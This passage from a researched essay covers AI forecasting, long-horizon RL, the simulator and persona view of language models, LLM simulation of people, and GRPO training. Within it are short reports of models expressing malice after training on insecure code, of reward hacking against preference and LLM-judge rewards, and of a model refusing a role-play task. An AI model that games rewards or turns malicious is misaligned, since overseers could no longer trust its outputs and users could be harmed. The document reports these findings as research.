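In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained school mathematics problems so that the answer to each became a number in the next. They trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, on single problems first, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, rewarding it only if its final answer was right. The table compares this with other training that used the same amount of computation.

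| Training | 1 problem | Chain of 2 | Chain of 5 | Chain of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 82.8% | 35.1% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Gradually longer chains | 86.0% | 58.5% | 9.8% | 2.2% |

If the untrained model's mistakes had been independent, it would have solved 0.828², or about 69%, of the chains of two, but it solved only about half that many. Keeping track of earlier results is evidently a separate skill, and practice on single problems barely improved it. Training on gradually longer chains improved both this skill and performance on other mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition for school students, this training raised the model's score from 5.1% to 10.5%, while ordinary RL on the single problems raised it to 6.9%.

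Lengthening tasks gradually works because it keeps rewards frequent. Suppose a model gets each link right 60% of the time. It completes a five-link chain in 8% of attempts, but a 20-link chain in only one attempt in about 27,000, so training on the long chain from the start would give it almost nothing to learn from. Once it has mastered 19 links, it usually reaches the twentieth and is often rewarded for getting it right. In a simplified mathematical model, Motwani and colleagues proved that the experience needed grows exponentially with length if training starts on the full task, but only polynomially if the task grows in stages, which is about as good as having a reward after every step.

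The chains have to be built from short problems with known answers, and few real projects come in that form. The model also still failed on nine out of ten chains of five problems. But other researchers have used similar methods on more realistic work. *KLong* (2026) describes an agent for very long tasks that first learned from long examples cut into pieces, then went through RL with progressively longer time limits.

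*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) isolated the effect of length more cleanly. Its tasks had the same rules and required the same reasoning, and differed only in how many actions they took to finish. Longer tasks made training severely unstable because the models struggled to find successful sequences of actions and it was hard to tell which actions had mattered.

Two ways of shortening the horizon made training more stable and improved performance on Sudoku, web navigation and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a traffic jam. One was to give the model larger actions that combine several steps. In Rush Hour, such an action might move a car several squares at once. The other was to divide the goal into subgoals. Models trained with shorter horizons also did better on longer versions of the tasks, which they had not been trained on.

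Such transfer can fail. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small language model learned four-step tasks perfectly by imitating correct solutions, but completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and none of the 16-step ones. On the eight-step tasks, it chose the right action 69% of the time after the fourth step, even when all the earlier steps were correct. At that rate, it would get all four remaining steps right about 22% of the time, close to the 25% observed. It could learn the longer tasks when given examples of that length. So training on short tasks can replace much of the training on long ones, but perhaps not all.

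### What is left of the original argument

Delay still increases the training needed, but the length of a job is a poor guide to its effective horizon length. The proportional formula probably greatly overestimates the training needed for a long project that people can divide into stages and check along the way. It could underestimate the training needed for a project that gives no sign of success until the end, because the chance of ever earning the reward may fall exponentially with the project's length. Starting a new field of science may be closer to that second case than writing a large program is.

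Cotra's main reason for expecting long horizons has also weakened. By 2022, Cotra thought that automating AI research might be enough to have a transformative effect, and that the first systems to do it might not have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do.

Measured time horizons don't show which of Cotra's horizon classes was right. They describe the length of task that a finished model can complete, and *i underestimated ai capabilities again* cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. Cotra's horizon describes how quickly feedback arrives during training, and a model could learn to do a day's work mostly from feedback that arrives within a second. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at the forecast, rules out Cotra's short class because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are not yet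 AGI, but this argument also relies on the length of tasks that finished models can complete.

The horizon also affects the forecast date less than it did in 2020, because effective compute has grown so quickly. Astral Codex Ten estimates that it has grown 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra expected 3.6-fold, and attributes most of the difference to better algorithms. If that rate continued, developers would have enough compute for a horizon a million times longer after about six years, rather than the 15 to 25 years that Cotra's assumptions imply.

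## Can a model trained only to predict text act as an agent?

A base model can act as an agent on short tasks, as researchers had shown by 2022 using only a prompt. It is harder to say whether prediction alone could produce an agent capable of most human work, because developers started adding RL long before they had found the limits of prompting.

### Agents as products of a rule

In 2022 a writer called Janus proposed treating language models as simulators. On this view, a model is a rule for continuing text, much as the laws of physics are a rule for continuing the state of the world. Physics governs both a chess player trying to win and a falling rock, but has no goal itself. Similarly, a language model can continue a story about a swindler, a detective or the weather. The swindler has a goal, but on this view the model does not, and it would produce the detective's next sentence just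 as readily.

The training method gives this view some support. During pre-training, the model's output never changes what it sees next, so training never rewards it for influencing events. The corridor robot's policy is the agent, whereas one language model can produce many agents with incompatible goals, any of which can disappear when the scene changes.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, took up Janus's idea and compared a model in conversation to an improvising actor who hasn't yet settled who the character is. Their example is the game of 20 questions. A model asked to think of an object doesn't choose one, but only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. When the player gives up and asks what the object was, the model names something that fits those answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different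 object that fits equally well. Similarly, many possible characters fit the start of a conversation, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

A model can commit to an object by writing it down in notes that the player can't see. A simulated agent can keep to a plan in the same way.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that the simulator has no beliefs or goals, and that a simulated character only role-plays having them. But they accept that this distinction starts to matter less once the character can send emails. It matters even less for a forecast of agent simulation, because when a simulated accountant balances the books, the accounting work has actually been done.

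### How a prompt selects an agent

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one list of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed everything on both lists, including the contradictions. Each article contained ten statements by one author. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text of 10,000 articles. The training data didn't identify the authors or indicate that there were different kinds of author.

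Even so, after five statements, a simple readout of the network's internal state identified the type of author 98% of the time. That is about as well as any method could do if the lists are equally long and share no statements. An author who believes both lists will pick all five statements from the same list one time in 16, and will then look the same as an author who believes only that list. Authors who believe both lists wrote a third of the articles, so even a perfect guesser would be wrong about 2% of the time.

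Andreas could also choose which group of authors the network imitated. When he set the network's internal state to its average for articles by the first group, 89% of the resulting text matched that group's beliefs. The network could therefore write like an author with consistent beliefs about the imaginary world, even though the network as a whole did not encode one consistent set of beliefs.

A prompt similarly gives a large language model evidence about who is writing, and the model continues as that sort of writer would. Andreas describes a test using questions that people on the internet usually get wrong, such as ones about urban legends. With an ordinary prompt, the model answered about 38% truthfully. With a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", it answered 58% truthfully, and with one full of conspiracy theories, less than 20%. None of the prompts contained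 the answers, so the model must have known more than it showed under the ordinary one. But a prompt can make the model answer as an expert only if the model can simulate one, and even with the Professor Smith prompt it was wrong 42% of the time.

### Would a simulated agent be capable enough?

Mistakes accumulate over long tasks, as they did in the chains of mathematics problems. If a simulated engineer makes a mistake it can't undo in 1% of steps, it will finish a 1,000-step job about once in 23,000 attempts. People also make mistakes, but they usually repair them. A model's training text contains too few of those repairs, because writers tend to publish the corrected version.

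A mistake can also change which agent the model is simulating. Suppose the model assigns a 90% chance that the text is by an expert, who errs in 2% of steps, and a 10% chance that it is by a novice, who errs in 20%. The chance of a mistake in the next step is 3.8%. After one mistake, the probability that the text is by an expert falls to 47%, and the chance of another mistake rises to about 11%. Even a model that predicts text perfectly would become more likely to err after a mistake, since a document with one mistake is more likely to contain another.

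Long projects also leave few complete records. Finished programs and papers rarely show how people produced them, which is the problem Steven Byrnes raised about learning from research essays. A model can partly make up for this by combining shorter pieces of work. For example, thousands of people have described how they fixed a single bug, and a large project involves fixing many bugs. But it's much harder to find examples of someone deciding, months into a project, that the whole design was wrong.

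Andreas thought that the language models of 2022 also lacked some parts an agent needs, including ways to form long-term memories and solve planning problems. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, but a planner may have to search for as long as the problem requires. Writing out intermediate steps gives the model more computation but uses up its context window, the amount of text it can take into account. Context windows held a few thousand tokens in 2022 and have since become far longer, which has eased this problem.

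Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that a longer context window will not solve the memory problem. Someone who spends years on a new subject ends up with ideas they could not have expressed at the start. To imitate that person, a model would have to go through the same learning, and Byrnes thinks the ideas are far beyond what a model with fixed parameters can infer from its context. A developer could keep training the model as it works, but the new ability would come from the training program rather than from imitation. This objection would be much weaker if a model could learn enough from its context alone to do a year's work.

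An imitator can be better than the people it imitates in at least two ways. The simpler way is to leave out their occasional mistakes. If every bookkeeper in the training text gets a certain kind of entry right 70% of the time, and their errors are scattered among many wrong answers, a good predictor will give the right answer a probability of 70%. Software that always picks the most probable answer will then be right every time. This method fails when people share a misconception, and larger models were less truthful than smaller ones on the urban-legend questions under the ordinary prompt.

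The other way is to ask for an unusually good result. Suppose a model learns from the logs of robots that wandered at random through the two-square corridor, and each log begins with the number of moves the robot took. The robots took six moves on average, but a quarter of them went straight to the exit in two. Given a new log that begins "2 moves", the model will predict "right" both times, so it will always do as well as the luckiest robots.

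In a corridor of a hundred squares, only about one random run in 10³⁰ goes straight to the exit, so the logs won't include one. To produce such a run, the model would have to learn that faster robots moved right more often and extend the pattern. It might do that in a corridor, but it is less clear what a model would do with a prompt announcing a cure for Alzheimer's disease, because most existing documents that begin that way are fiction, advertising or mistakes.

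### The Direct Approach

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposes a way to estimate, without settling each of these arguments, when this route might succeed. Its method, the Direct Approach, assumes that a model is competent if an expert can't tell its work from a person's, since any serious defect would reveal the difference. The remaining task is to estimate how much text the expert needs to see.

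A model's *loss* is its average penalty per token, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Part of the loss comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, and no model can remove that. The remaining loss comes from the model's own errors. It also equals the average evidence that each token of human writing gives an ideal judge that a person wrote it. If the judge starts with no opinion, then on average

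ln(odds) = number of tokens × remaining loss

To reach odds of 10 to 1, the judge needs ln(10), or 2.30 nats. At a remaining loss of 0.01 nats per token, that takes 2.30 ÷ 0.01 = 230 tokens, which is a long paragraph. If the remaining loss is ten times smaller, it takes 2,300 tokens.

Human judges miss most of this evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the number of tokens by a *slowdown factor*. They had no measurements of this factor. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses a median of 53, from a poll of Epoch AI staff.

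The last step is to find how much training would make the remaining loss small enough. For this they used the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers had fitted to more than 400 language models:

remaining loss = A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. With DeepMind's constants and the best split between N and D, the requirements are roughly as follows.

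| Remaining loss (nats per token) | Tokens for an ideal judge | Tokens for a human judge | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23 | 1,200 | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 0.01 | 230 | 12,000 | 6 × 10³² FLOP |
| 0.001 | 2,300 | 120,000 | 2 × 10³⁹ FLOP |

Each tenfold increase in the length of text a model can write convincingly takes about three million times as much computation, so the forecast depends heavily on the length required. Epoch AI based its range on scientific papers because automating science would probably be transformative. It estimated that a typical paper is 5,600 tokens long. With a slowdown of 53, a model would need about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP to pass for a scientist over the length of one paper. The largest training run at the time had used about 10²⁵ FLOP.

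Epoch AI combined a wide range of requirements with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, and estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2029 and 90% by 2084. These estimates already include a downward adjustment to the requirements, because the method gives an upper bound on them. A model may become transformative without being able to pass for a person, just as a chess program can be superhuman without playing like a person.

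Different versions of the model gave very different dates. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, a 2024 guide to the method, reported a median of 2033 from the interactive version and 2054 from a version that Epoch AI published as code. When Convergence Analysis required ten times as much convincing text, the 2033 median moved to 2057. When it assumed that human judges were only two to five times slower than an ideal judge, the median moved to 2076, because sharper judges are harder to fool. Correcting errors that Epoch AI researchers had found in the Chinchilla law moved the 2054 median to 2044.

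In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting, though he expected existing models to be even worse. His central estimate of the training compute required was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP, with 10⁴⁰ as a reasonable upper limit. Epoch AI also warned readers not to take the published dates as its authors' overall view. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gave a more cautious 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043.

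One reader of Barnett's proposal pointed out that the scaling law ignores the quality of the data. Developers may already have used most of the scientific papers they can get, and training on more web pages could keep reducing the average loss without making a model better at science.

Average loss can also hide rare but important errors. Suppose a model writes perfect 5,600-token papers except for one crucial plus or minus sign, which it gets right half the time. That error adds only 0.69 nats to the loss over the whole paper, or about 0.0001 per token. By the formula, even an ideal judge would need about 19,000 tokens, more than three papers, to reach odds of 10 to 1, even though half of the model's papers would be wrong. A very small remaining loss is therefore good evidence of fluency but weaker evidence of competence, especially in work where a few decisions matter far more than the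 rest.

### What prediction alone delivered

The clearest early successes were on small, well-defined tasks. In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between writing its reasoning and choosing an action. They gave PaLM, a Google base model, one or two examples of this and no further training. PaLM beat agents trained by imitation or RL by 34 percentage points in a text game about household chores, and by 10 points in a simulated online shop.

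AutoGPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, was much more ambitious. A user typed in a goal, such as researching a market, and AutoGPT prompted GPT-4 to write a plan and choose a command. It ran the command, added the result to the next prompt and repeated the process. BabyAGI, released around the same time, kept a list of tasks and had a language model add to it and reorder it. Both programs attracted enormous interest, but users soon found that they often repeated the same steps or strayed from the goal.

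Those failures are what one would expect if errors accumulate, but they don't cleanly test what a model trained only to predict text can do, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 with RL to give answers that people liked. That training was very different from practising long tasks, though. Later base models provide little better evidence, because developers mostly publish agent scores for finished models. A low score for a base model would also be hard to interpret, since a different prompt might have led it to simulate a more capable agent.

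### What survives of the simulator account

Leading models are now trained with a great deal of RL, so they are no longer pure predictors. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the simulator account still explains much of these models' behaviour. In their view, pre-training teaches a model to simulate a huge range of characters, or *personas*, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

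Some evidence that models learn to simulate characters comes from training with unexpected side effects. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code for people who hadn't asked for insecure code, the model also began to express a desire to harm humans. Nothing in the code mentioned harming anyone, but a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. When the researchers trained on the same code but changed the requests to ask for insecure code, the model didn't begin to express this desire. The model had apparently learned what sort of character would write the code, as well as how to write it.

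Measurements inside models support the same conclusion. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, one pattern of activity strongly controlled this malicious behaviour and also appeared when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. In other models, researchers found a direction in the network's activity that separates the Assistant from other personas. This direction was present before the later training, when it represented helpful, professional people.

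Marks and colleagues are less sure that the Assistant explains everything. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which a user promises to flip a coin and assign a pleasant task for heads or a harmful one for tails. The model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's, but the Assistant's preferences somehow still affected its prediction of the coin flip. It predicted heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across many versions of this test, the base model usually gave each side about 50%.

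There are several ways to interpret such results. At one extreme, the network has no goals of its own and only simulates characters that do. At the other, it has its own goals and plays the Assistant only while that serves them. Between these extremes, training might create a simple mechanism for switching between personas. For example, a model rewarded for keeping users talking might learn to switch to whichever character held their attention, even if none of the characters had that aim.

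RL can create agents without any characters to draw on, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go from random play. Marks and colleagues think it usually won't do so in a language model, because adapting an existing persona is easier than building a new agent. They expect this to become less certain as developers use more RL, though they saw no clear weakening of this tendency during 2025, when RL training grew substantially.

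Most of their evidence concerns character, such as honesty, malice and preferences, and less of it concerns where skill comes from. A model could keep a persona from its training text but learn most of its skill at long tasks from reward. In one experiment they cite, further training on hard chess puzzles seemed to give small language models an ability that the base models lacked.

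## How well do language models simulate people?

Researchers can test the simulator account by comparing simulated people with real ones. They have asked models to predict the average opinion of a group, one individual's answers to a questionnaire, or a single choice in an experiment. They have also had models play a character through a long series of actions. This last task matters most for forecasting agent simulation, but it is the hardest to compare with what a real person would do. As *Who are you?* (2026) notes, most work on imitating individuals has used survey answers or decisions in games.

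### A town of 25 characters

In *Generative Agents* (2023), a language model played all 25 inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town. Each character started with a short biography, and software kept a written log of what the character saw and did. Before each decision, the software gave the model the log entries that scored highest for recency, importance and relevance to the situation. The model rated importance itself, giving 2 out of 10 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone on a date. The model also added broader conclusions to the log two or three times a day, such as that one student was devoted to his research.

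The model also wrote a plan for each character's day. Without a plan, a character might eat lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at 1, because lunch seemed reasonable each time.

The researchers gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Within two simulated days, 12 others had heard about it, and five came. Of the seven who stayed away, three said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

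A hundred people then ranked the characters' answers to interview questions by how believable they were. The full system beat versions with less memory or no planning. It also beat non-expert crowdworkers who had watched a replay of a character's life and answered in that character's voice. But a believable character can still get things wrong. One described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. None of the characters had a real counterpart, so the experiment couldn't test whether a real person would have acted the same way.

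### Copies of a thousand real people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou et al., 2024) compared simulated survey answers with real ones. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views. The researchers put each transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, and their consistency gives a realistic ceiling for the accuracy of any simulation.

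In the original version of the study, the simulations matched 69% of people's answers to the General Social Survey, a standard American survey. People matched 81% of their own answers when they retook the survey, so the study's headline score is 85% (69 divided by 81). Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 71% on the same scale, so the interview added about 14 points.

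An updated version used Claude Opus 5.5 and removed duplicated questions. It also tested the simulations on economic games, in which people decide how much money to share or whether to cooperate. The errors are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in games |
|---|---|---|
| Model with demographic details | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Model with interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
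| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

On the survey, the interview and survey data together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of simulations based only on demographics and the consistency of people's own answers. They also made the simulations more specific to each person. With only demographic details, the model agreed with a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time, and with the actual person 61% of the time. With the fuller information, it agreed with the no-information simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

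The simulations did much worse on the games. Assuming that everyone would make the average choice gives an error of 0.28, and none of the simulations clearly beat that. Park and colleagues attribute this to "hyper-rationality", meaning that the simulated players came closer than real people to the choices that earn the most money. An interview seems to be a better guide to what people think of themselves than to what they do when money is at stake.

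### Predicting groups

Averages should be easier to predict than individuals, because personal quirks partly cancel out. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, asked 45 models to predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and risky choices. The score is roughly

100 × (1 − model's error ÷ error from assuming equal shares)

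Suppose 70% of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question. Predicting an even split would be off by 20 percentage points. A prediction of 62% yes is off by 8 points, which is 60% less, so it scores 60.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8. Models predicted stated opinions better than choices, and on conspiracy beliefs and Machiavellian attitudes even the best often did worse than a guess that splits responses equally among the answers. Extra reasoning didn't help, and Claude's score fell to 39.5 when it reasoned first. *OmniSimulator* (2026) also found that a model's built-in thinking mode barely improved its simulation of users.

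Newer models can predict average opinion quite closely. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 misplaced about 6% of a group's answers on opinion surveys. A small specialised model did equally well, though it was worse on new questions. But groups within a country often answer alike, so the national result is already a close guess for each of them. On one set of questions, using it for every group gave an error of 5.6%, compared with 4.5% for the small model.

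Predicting how an experiment will change people's behaviour is harder. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) looked at cases where human studies had found an effect. Half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite effect.

### Centaur and its critics

Centaur is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained further to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained it on written records of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Each record describes what a participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. Training penalised the model only for errors in predicting the participant's responses.

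On participants who were not in its training data, Centaur had an average loss of 0.44 nats per response, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. This means Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, against 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur also beat Llama on kinds of experiment that Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data, including logical reasoning.

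Centaur can also play through an experiment by itself, with its own earlier choices in the prompt instead of a person's. In a game where players repeatedly choose between two options with uncertain rewards, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. It also explored the less familiar option about as much as people did. Centaur generated a sequence of actions here, but the sequence was short and had only two options at each step.

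Critics doubted that Centaur was using the task at all. Someone who has pressed J several times may be likely to press it again, and a model can learn such habits without knowing what J stands for. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) found that Centaur could beat the psychologists' models even when the prompt left out the task. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) replaced the instructions in four tasks with an order to choose J every time. Centaur mostly ignored the order and still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models. But it predicted them less well than it had with the real instructions, so those instructions had some effect.

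Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test on 27 experiments, using eight smaller models trained on the same data. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over random guessing. When the researchers replaced the details of what participants had seen with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", the models did worse than random guessing. On most tasks, then, earlier choices alone were not enough for the models to predict what people would do. But scores that low suggest that the strange prompts also confused the models, so the test may exaggerate how much they relied on the missing details.

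Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, raise the different objection that Centaur lacks the basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. These flaws are a serious problem for a theory of the mind but much less of one for agent simulation, because an accountant with an inhumanly good memory would still be a good accountant.

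### Passing for human in conversation

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 Turing tests of up to five minutes each, in which a judge had to tell a person from a machine. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person in 73% of its games when its prompt told it to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, and in 36% when it had only minimal instructions. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of its games, so they weren't just guessing.

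*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that three systems won at least half their games when given suitable prompts. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish, which has far less training text than English.

The same model was much more convincing when prompted to play a character, which fits the simulator account. But the judges rarely tested that character's abilities, making small talk in 61% of games and checking knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The games were also short, with a median of eight messages. By the Direct Approach's estimate, that is probably too little text for a human judge to catch even a fairly flawed imitation.

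### Base models and finished assistants

GPT-4.5 and Claude had further training after they learned to predict text. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected 26 million responses from 208,000 participants in psychology experiments to test whether such training makes models better or worse at predicting people's responses. Base models, which haven't had this further training, predicted the responses better than their post-trained counterparts in almost every comparison.

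The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But for instruction-tuned models in Alibaba's Qwen family, the difference grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models were improving. One likely reason is that people make predictable mistakes that developers train models to avoid.

SimBench seems to show the opposite, since its best base model scored only 15.9, but Hu and colleagues tested base and finished models differently. They asked finished models to state what percentage of people would choose each answer, but read base models' predictions from their next-token probabilities. A pollster can estimate how strangers will vote without behaving like them, and finished models may similarly be better at predicting people's answers but worse at imitating people. When Hu and colleagues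 compared base models with finished versions of the same models, further training helped on questions where most people agreed and hurt where opinion was most divided.

Neither study isolates the effect of RL, since developers usually also train assistants on written examples of good answers. RL might make a model more human-like if the reward favours human-like behaviour. In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) first trained a base model with 8 billion parameters on 21 million interactions, which raised its average score on 23 simulation tests from 26.9 to 41.1. They then added RL, and the final model came first or joint first on eight of the tests, more than any of the leading general models they compared it with. But when a second language model supplied the reward by judging the answers, the trained model also learned tricks that raised its reward.

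### Human-like or capable?

Predicting average opinion is weak evidence that a model can simulate a capable agent, because it mostly requires knowledge about people. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but at only 0.48 with scores on competition mathematics. Matching one person's survey answers requires a model to simulate a consistent character, but not to carry out tasks as that character.

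A model that always takes the most profitable option in an economic game imitates people poorly and can score badly on tests of single choices, but it might negotiate better. So the gap between base models and finished assistants doesn't show that the assistants are worse agents. Base models keep getting better at predicting people, which is more relevant to this forecast because it suggests that pre-training is still producing better simulations.

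The most direct evidence comes from simulations of long courses of action. The Smallville simulation ran long enough to need memory and planning, but its judges scored how believable the agents were rather than the results of their actions. Much of the agents' consistency also came from the software that stored and retrieved their memories, so a base model alone might have done far worse.

### Simulated users as training partners

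Simulated people can also help train other agents. For example, training an agent to handle refunds with RL may require far more conversations than a company can arrange with real customers, so a second language model can play the customer.

RL may exploit any difference between simulated and real customers. Suppose 95% of simulated customers give all the necessary details in their first message, but only half of real customers do. An agent that never asks questions will succeed with 95% of the simulated customers. If asking questions makes 10% of customers give up, an agent that asks will succeed with only 90%. RL will therefore favour the agent that never asks, which will fail half the real customers.

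Simulated users seem to be easier on AI agents than real people are. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The simulators inflated the agents' success rates and gave uniformly positive feedback, even though real users were often dissatisfied. Specialised training can reduce this gap. On a measure of how realistically users react to an agent, the OdysSim model scored 93.2, close to the 93.5 scored by real users.

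A realistic simulator is useful for training agents only if the skills they learn carry over to real people. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this kind of training, describes one encouraging case, a system called UserRL that trained agents with simulated users on tasks such as travel planning and persuasion. A mid-sized open model trained this way beat proprietary models, and tests with real people confirmed the result.

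Other evidence comes only from more simulations. In *MIMESIS* (2026), agents practised with simulated users and were then tested with GPT-5.6 playing the user. On a search task not used in training, the best agent scored 52.0, up from 32.8 before training. The skill carried over to a new task, but different language models may share the same unrealistic habits when they play users. Models can also fail in ways that people wouldn't. Claude Opus refused to play a user whom the agent was supposed to persuade, so the agents scored zero regardless of their ability.

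Simulated colleagues would be harder to get right than customers. A colleague has to remember what the team decided last month, know things the agent doesn't, and object when a plan is bad, while a customer has to stay in character for a few minutes. None of these studies trained agents with simulated colleagues. If simulated colleagues are as agreeable as simulated customers, an agent could learn that it never needs to check its plans with anyone.

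## What happened when reinforcement learning was added to language models?

RL first made language models more helpful in conversation, then much better at mathematics and code, and then able to carry out long tasks with tools. By 2025, adding RL to a language model had become the standard way to build a leading model. Researchers still disagree about how much of this skill comes from RL and how much the base model already had.

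### From pleasing raters to checking answers

Preference training, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT in 2022, was the first widespread use of reinforcement learning on language models. Its reward comes from a second model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. Preference training makes a language model more useful, but too much of it teaches the model to earn high rewards without giving better answers, as Karpathy warned.

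In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained with RL to reason at length before answering. OpenAI published few details of the method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which performed about as well as o1, and explained how it had trained the model. Many groups then tried to reproduce the work, and within months *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveyed their results.

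R1 reasoned well but could not use a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek had also done little RL on software engineering, because checking each attempt took too long. Other developers were already training agents. OpenAI's Deep Research, released in February 2025, learned through RL on tasks that required a web browser and code. OpenAI followed it in May with Codex, a coding agent. During this kind of training, the model repeatedly issues commands and reads the results, as AutoGPT did, until it submits its work for scoring.

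### How DeepSeek used verifiable rewards

RL with verifiable rewards means RL on tasks whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an especially simple case, a model called R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying RL directly to a base model. Each training step went as follows:

1. The training program picked 32 questions in mathematics, code or logic.
2. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, with its reasoning first and its answer at the end.
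3. A checker scored every attempt. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming it ran the code on a set of tests. Attempts also earned a reward for following the required format.
4. The program compared each attempt with the others at the same question and gave it a weight, called its *advantage*.
5. The program adjusted the model to make attempts with positive weights more likely and attempts with negative weights less likely.

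The comparison in the fourth step gives the method its name, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The formula is

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58.

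| Correct attempts out of 8 | Weight of each correct attempt | Weight of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large weight. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing from the question.

The weight applies to the whole attempt, so a correct answer also reinforces any bad steps that came before it. Comparing attempts partly fixes this. Suppose a bad habit appears in one of the two correct attempts and in five of the six wrong ones. Its total weight is 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2, so training discourages it. A simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, throws away the wrong attempts and trains the model to copy the correct ones, bad habits included. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel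 and Saxe, 2026) uses this difference to explain why rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first in its experiments but GRPO overtook it.

GRPO also takes less compute than PPO, the older standard method, which usually trains a second large network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. Like PPO, it limits how much one update can change the model.

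DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek rewarded only the answer and the format.

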